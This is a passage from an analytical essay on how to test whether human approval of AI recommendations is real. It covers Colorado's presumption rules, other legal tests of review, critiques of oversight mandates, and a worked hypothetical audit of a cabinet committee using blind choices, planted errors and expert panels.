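The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The listed uses include some in courts, policing, migration and public benefits. A system that advised a cabinet on general policy would probably fall outside those uses.

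### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone furthest in making organisations prove that human review was real. The Colorado General Assembly's law covers automated technology that a business uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person, such as one on hiring, lending, housing, insurance or public benefits. According to the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 to clarify the law before it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

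The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the deployer (the organisation using the tool) reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Under Rule 6.3, the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

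- They made "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the automated technology).
- They had the time reasonably necessary for that review.
- They had the authority to conduct it and the expertise to understand the subject.
- The deployer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The score is still presumed to have influenced the decision because the manager saw it. The employer can probably rebut that presumption if it has evidence of the manager's review, but it can't if the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

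The presumption would often be wrong as a description of what happens. In Dane County, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, so the recommendation changed only a small share of decisions. The presumption makes more sense as a rule about who must produce the evidence. An applicant can't know how long a manager spent on an application, but an employer can record that, along with any choice the manager made before seeing the score.

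The last item on the list is the weakest evidence, because a decision against the score may have been random or prejudiced. An employer could also create such evidence by telling managers to pass over the top-ranked candidate now and then. The rules would be safer if deployers also had to show that their departures from the tool were reasonable.

If the tool is covered, a rejected applicant can request a human review. The employer must finish the review within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in it. Excluding AI gives the second reviewer a better chance of reaching an independent judgment, although they may still see the first decision and prefer not to embarrass a colleague.

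Business groups opposed parts of the October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the presumption should be narrowed to match the statute, asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication, and complained that the state had not estimated the costs. The costs are a fair concern, because someone has to create and store the evidence for every decision, even the easy ones. Employers may also respond by lengthening their forms without improving their reviews.

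It is too early to know which will happen. As of early December, the rules were adopted but not yet final, and a court had paused enforcement until two weeks after it decides a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation. Covering a tool only triggers duties such as telling the applicant what role the tool played, and doesn't imply that the decision was wrong or discriminatory.

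California's rules, which also apply from 1 January 2027, cover fewer tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool does not meet that threshold if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The hiring manager in Colorado's example would probably meet these conditions. The biggest practical difference is that Colorado starts by assuming the score mattered.

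### What each test would accept as proof

The tests would accept very different evidence that an approval was substantive, and each could miss some kind of rubber stamp.

| Test | Covers general policy? | Main evidence of real review | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U.S. Telecom* and *Morgan* | Yes | A final decision by the agency, with adequate written reasons | Good reasons that nobody at the agency examined |
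| *Tameside* | Yes | A briefing with the relevant facts, and reasonable inquiries | A good briefing that the minister did not read |
| UK and EU data protection law | No | A reviewer with authority and competence who assessed the case | A reviewer who goes through the steps but spots no errors |
| Article 14 | Mostly not | A system designed for oversight, with trained staff | An overseer who could intervene but never does |
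| California | No | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | A reviewer who looks at other information but always defers |
| Colorado | No | Records of other information, time, authority and expertise | A well-documented review that did not affect the decision |

The invented river board helps show how much the choice of test matters. It approved a building limit based only on its AI system's rainfall figures, which stopped in 2005. An American court would be unlikely to question the members about their reasoning, but it might strike down the rule if a resident had submitted current rainfall figures and the board had ignored them. In Britain, a challenger could argue that any reasonable board would have asked for newer records, and the 2005 cut-off would make that argument fairly strong. If Colorado's evidence rules applied to policy, the board would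 have trouble showing that it had independently analysed substantial information. The afternoon it spent on the proposal would not help much, because it spent none of that time on the rainfall.

None of these laws makes approval depend on a measured catch rate. That is partly sensible, because a court usually has one decision in front of it and can't estimate a rate from that. But regulators and auditors see many decisions, and could ask for test results as well as procedures. The Colorado list would work well as a record of whether a reviewer had the means to judge a proposal. Planted errors could separately test whether reviewers with those means find mistakes.

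### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Some critics think better tests of human review would not solve the main problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that most people can't do what these policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and have trouble judging how accurate an algorithm is. The policies can therefore make things worse, because a government can adopt a faulty tool it would otherwise have struggled to justify, on the grounds that a human has the final say. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

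Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes. The public and its representatives would then review this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. If the agency could not show that the oversight works, Green would treat that as a reason not to use the algorithm, rather than a reason to let it decide alone.

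One reply is that humans do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles, such as giving reasons, protecting people's dignity, slowing a process down and taking responsibility. They share many of Green's worries, and argue that lawmakers should specify which role the person should perform. The distinction matters for a cabinet because voters can hold ministers responsible by removing them, even if the ministers are poor at checking forecasts. But the power to remove ministers later does not make their approval substantive, and it is less useful if they never knew what they were approving.

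A second reply is that oversight often fails because organisations set it up badly. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, suitable access to information, self-control and the right intentions. Some evidence supports this, including the results from law students who had clickable quotations and from Allegheny County hotline staff who could look up records themselves. Green could fairly answer that many governments provide neither kind of help, and that a rule requiring only a human signature allows them not to.

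In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and recommends safeguards such as limited terms for overseers, collective decisions and a second level of people who check the first. Extra levels will help less if everyone relies on the same AI briefing.

Green's criticism is strongest for tools whose main flaw is in the design. For example, public review of Poland's profiling formula before adoption would have covered the choice that counsellors could not correct. His proposal is harder to apply to a cabinet's AI adviser, because the system's quality may vary from one subject to the next, and approving it once does little to show whether next year's pension forecast will be sound. The legislature or board that approves the tool could also be a rubber stamp. It would review a long technical justification,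 probably written by the agency that wants the tool and perhaps drafted with AI, so it would need its own information and tests as much as the cabinet does.

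## A combined test for one ratifying body

A government could use blind choices, planted errors and outside review on the same body in the same year. For example, a hypothetical cabinet committee for regional development might receive 120 AI recommendations a year on matters such as grants, land use and bus routes. For each case, officials write a file without using the AI system, setting out the facts and at least three options. The AI system then recommends one of those options.

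The auditor picks 30 of the 120 proposals at random. For these, the committee records its choice from the case file alone, then sees the recommendation and makes its binding decision as usual. For the other 90, it sees the file and the recommendation together. The auditor also adds ten proposals in which the case file is correct but the AI's advice contains a planted error serious enough to make the recommended option wrong.

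| Measure | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agreement | 21 of 30 | 70% | 51% to 85% |
| Agreement when the committee sees the advice | 81 of 90 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| Influence | | 20 points | 2 to 38 points |
| Catch rate | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |

The standard error of the influence is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 90), or about 9 points, and the interval extends roughly two standard errors each way. The advice probably influences the committee, but its influence could be small or large.

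### Whether bad advice moves the committee less

Good advice should change some decisions, so an influence of 20 points is not a fault. The committee would have a problem if bad advice influenced it as much as good advice. It approved six of the ten planted errors, so it agreed with bad advice 60% of the time, compared with 90% for ordinary advice. But it might have agreed less with the bad advice simply because the options were worse, so the gap doesn't establish that bad advice influenced it less.

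To find out, the auditor could give a comparable committee the same ten case files without any recommendation. Suppose this committee picks the wrong option in two of them.

| | Ordinary advice | Advice with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without seeing the advice | 70% | 20% |
| Agreement after seeing the advice | 90% | 60% |
| Influence | 20 points | 40 points |
| Share of disagreement that the advice removed | 20/30 = 67% | 40/80 = 50% |

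Bad advice moved the committee by twice as many points as good advice, mainly because there was more disagreement to remove. It removed a somewhat smaller share of that disagreement. The last row gives this share, calculated on the assumption that advice never pushes members away from the recommended option. An auditor should publish both figures, since the influence row alone would make this committee look gullible.

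Which errors the committee caught also matters. Suppose three of the planted errors contradicted the case file and the committee caught all three, while the other seven required outside information and it caught one. If the kind of error made no difference, all three would be among the four catches only about one time in 30. A committee with this pattern would need better outside information more than extra reading time. The auditor should plan this comparison beforehand, because ten results can be divided in so many ways that one division will probably look striking by chance.

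### Reading the results together

The table below shows how four kinds of committee would score. It assumes that blind agreement is 70%, that all the ordinary recommendations are sound, and that members working without advice would pick the wrong option in 20% of the planted cases. Every refusal of a flawed proposal counts as a catch.

| Pattern | Agreement when shown | Influence | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
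|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 100% | 30 points | 0% | 0% |
| Informed agreement | 95% | 25 points | 80% | 5% |
| Random refusal | 90% | 20 points | 10% | 10% |
| Disregard of the advice | 70% | 0 points | 80% | 30% |
| The invented committee | 90% | 20 points | 40% | 10% |

Influence clearly identifies only the committee that disregards the advice. The catch rate separates informed agreement from rubber-stamping and random refusal, but a committee that never opens the advice scores as well as an informed one. It avoids most of the planted errors because it was going to choose something else anyway. This committee can be identified by its high false refusal rate, or by asking members to name the flaw in the advice, since they would not know there was one.

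The invented committee has the same agreement and influence as one that refuses at random. But it refused 13 of the 100 recommendations that it saw from the start, including four of the ten with planted errors. Random refusals would include four or more of those ten only about 2% of the time. Disregard is also unlikely, because the interval for the false refusal rate runs from about 5% to 18%, well below 30%. The committee seems to be somewhere between a rubber stamp and informed agreement, and one year of data can't place it more precisely. It may also be careful about bus routes and careless about energy forecasts, a difference that wouldn't be visible in an average.

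Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on software security, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This check is useful, but Ghanem goes too far in concluding that someone who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. If the AI system is wrong 1% of the time, a year's 90 recommendations will contain no errors about 40% of the time, and a perfect reviewer would then override none of them.

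### Expert panels and disputed answers

The 10% false refusal rate assumes that all nine ordinary recommendations the committee refused were sound. An expert panel could check those nine, along with a random 27 of the 81 the committee approved. The panel should not know what the committee decided. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

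Suppose the panel finds flaws in three of the nine refused recommendations and one of the 27 approved ones. Since the auditor sampled a third of the approvals, the one flawed approval represents about three. The 90 recommendations therefore contained about six flawed ones, of which the committee caught three, or 50%. It also refused six of the roughly 84 sound ones, or 7%. The 50% estimate is fragile. It would have been 33% if the panel had found two flawed approvals in its sample, and 100% if it had found none.

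On these figures, the committee made nine wrong decisions, and automatic approval would have made six. The most demanding standard of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is that people and AI together should do better than either alone. The committee fails this standard if all mistakes count equally, but passes if approving a flawed policy does more than twice as much harm as refusing a sound one, which is plausible.

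The panel's results also help show whether the planted errors were realistic. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own flaws by the miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. Here the ratio is 50% / 60%, or 0.83. A ratio well above 1 would mean the AI's own mistakes are harder for the committee to spot, and that the planted errors make the committee look better than it is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which studies the time people save by using AI, cites evidence that planted defects can overstate detection in this way. With so few flaws, the invented committee's true ratio could easily be above or below 1.

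Experts will disagree about some recommendations. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that requirements such as fairness have several definitions, which cannot all be satisfied at once. The government and the opposition could each choose some of the panel's members, and a recommendation could count as flawed only if all the members agree that it is. The panel should also be able to label a recommendation "disputed", and the auditor should show how disputed cases affect the result. For example, if the panel split on two of the six refusals counted as mistaken, the estimated catch rate would be 50% or 63%, depending on how the auditor counted them.

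The auditor should write down the scoring rules before seeing any results. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, retracted a seemingly strong result (p < 0.001). The result had come from comparing one group's score on one measure with another group's score on a different measure. An auditor could make the same mistake by comparing a catch rate that counts any refusal with one that requires members to name the flaw.

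### Pooling years and committees

Three years of identical results would narrow the intervals to about 10 to 30 points for influence and 23% to 59% for the catch rate. But by then the government may have changed ministers, officials and the AI model. Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever the model changes. The auditor should therefore record the model's version and publish each year's results as well as the total.

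Pooling the tests of four similar committees would produce 40 planted-error results in one year, but the average could be misleading. If one committee caught all ten of its errors and the others caught two each, the pooled catch rate would be 40%, even though one committee's rate was 100% and the others' were 20%.

The results may also be less independent than they look. If the auditor gives the same ten errors to all four committees, all four will probably catch an obvious error and miss a subtle one. If half of the variation in results comes from the errors themselves, the 40 results provide only as much information as about 16 independent ones. *We Fixed the Scorer First* reports that its own planted-defect result did not hold up after a correction for this kind of clustering. Giving each committee different errors would help, but the auditor would then have to make sure the errors were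 equally difficult.

A government may want to use the audit to justify less review, for instance by letting routine grants through automatically. *Counting the Bandages* gives a simple rule for how many recommendations an auditor needs to check. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below some limit, the number is about 3 divided by that limit, and the auditor must find no errors. A 1% limit takes about 300 recommendations, which is two and a half years of this committee's work.

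### The auditor's independence

The auditor controls the random draw, the planted errors and the scoring, so the office that runs the AI system should not be the auditor. Neither should the cabinet secretariat, which depends on the ministers it would be grading. A national audit office that reports to parliament is probably the best choice in countries that have one. It would need its own budget for the test and access to the AI system's original output. It should avoid using the same AI system to write the planted errors or score the answers, because that system might overlook the same flaws again.

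The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, calls for regular external audits of human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It also relays Johann Laux's proposal for term limits or rotation, which would make auditors less likely to become too close to the people they assess. But a new auditor may write easier or harder errors, which would make results difficult to compare across years. A shared bank of tested errors would reduce that problem.

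### What to publish

The auditor should publish the counts behind every percentage, the intervals, the types of error and the number of disputed cases, and report results for approvals and refusals separately. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes how a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's application properly but reject another with one click because of a low score. A committee could similarly examine the proposals it dislikes and approve the rest without proper scrutiny.

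The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly. This risk and the small numbers are both reasons to publish results only for the committee as a whole. The auditor should release the text of the planted errors only after retiring them.

Somebody also has to decide what score is good enough. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2025 expert seminar, notes that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment. Parliament could set the threshold, but a single year's score should not decide whether a committee passes. If the standard were a 50% catch rate, a committee that catches half of all errors on average would still catch four or fewer out of ten 38% of the time.

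### How the committee could game the audit

*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes how a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, as when schools teach to the test. Every measure in this audit could fail in the same way.

| Measure | How to improve the score without reviewing better | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Find out or guess the AI's answer before making the blind choice | Run the AI system only after the committee has recorded its choice |
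| Catch rate | Send back anything unusual, or check only for familiar kinds of flaw | Publish the false refusal rate and change the kinds of flaw |
| False refusal rate | Approve nearly everything | Publish the catch rate beside it |
| Override rate | Change dates and wording | Count only changes of substance |
| Panel findings | Appoint sympathetic experts | Draw them by lot from a list that the opposition has also approved |

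Influence may be the easiest measure to distort, even by accident. After a year or two, members may know that the AI system usually prefers the cheapest option and choose that option themselves. If blind agreement rose from 70% to 85% as a result, influence would fall from 20 points to 5, even though members had only become better at predicting the advice. Asking members for a short reason with each blind choice would make this easier to notice.

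The committee could also keep awkward proposals out of the audit by withdrawing them or relabelling them as urgent. The auditor should count recommendations as the AI system issues them and publish how many never reached the committee.

### Published schemes for auditing human oversight

Most parts of this design already appear in official guidance, though mainly for decisions about individuals. The Dutch draft is the closest match. It treats the number of overrides as a starting point for investigation. It also suggests regularly giving reviewers misleading data or outputs that they ought to reject, and regularly having them make a decision without the algorithm. These exercises could provide a catch rate and blind agreement. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human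 intervention*.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, recommends that organisations log overrides with reasons, document their sampling method and sample size, and set target accuracy rates and tolerances in advance. It also recommends reporting the results to senior management, which makes sense for a bank that reviews loans. When the body being tested is a cabinet committee, the committee is itself the senior management, so the results need to go elsewhere.

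The EDPS suggests that audits examine how far people depend on automated decisions, whether they make their own judgment before seeing the output, and whether they have enough time and information. It cites the 95% agreement rate in Spain's VioGén system as an example of possible dependence. An auditor who also had results from blind choices and planted errors would have evidence of whether such a figure reflects dependence or independent agreement.

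Ghanem's list of indicators is the most similar academic proposal. It includes the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, the share of decisions where they record a judgment before seeing the machine's verdict, and whom they report to. Ghanem has not tried it on real reviewers. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues would add the cost of oversight and reviewers' knowledge, motivation and mental workload, which could help explain why reviewers miss faults. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting who oversees what, but say methods for evaluating whether oversight works still need to be established. No government appears to have published such a combined test of a body that approves policy.

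Cost is one likely reason. If three experts each spent a day on every recommendation in the panel's sample, the panel alone would take 108 working days. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining cheap checklists with more expensive testing when the checklist leaves doubt. A government could check every committee's powers, staffing and reading time each year, and run the full test on committees whose answers raise concerns. It should also test a few committees at random, because a committee that approves everything without real review would still pass the checklist if its paperwork were good.
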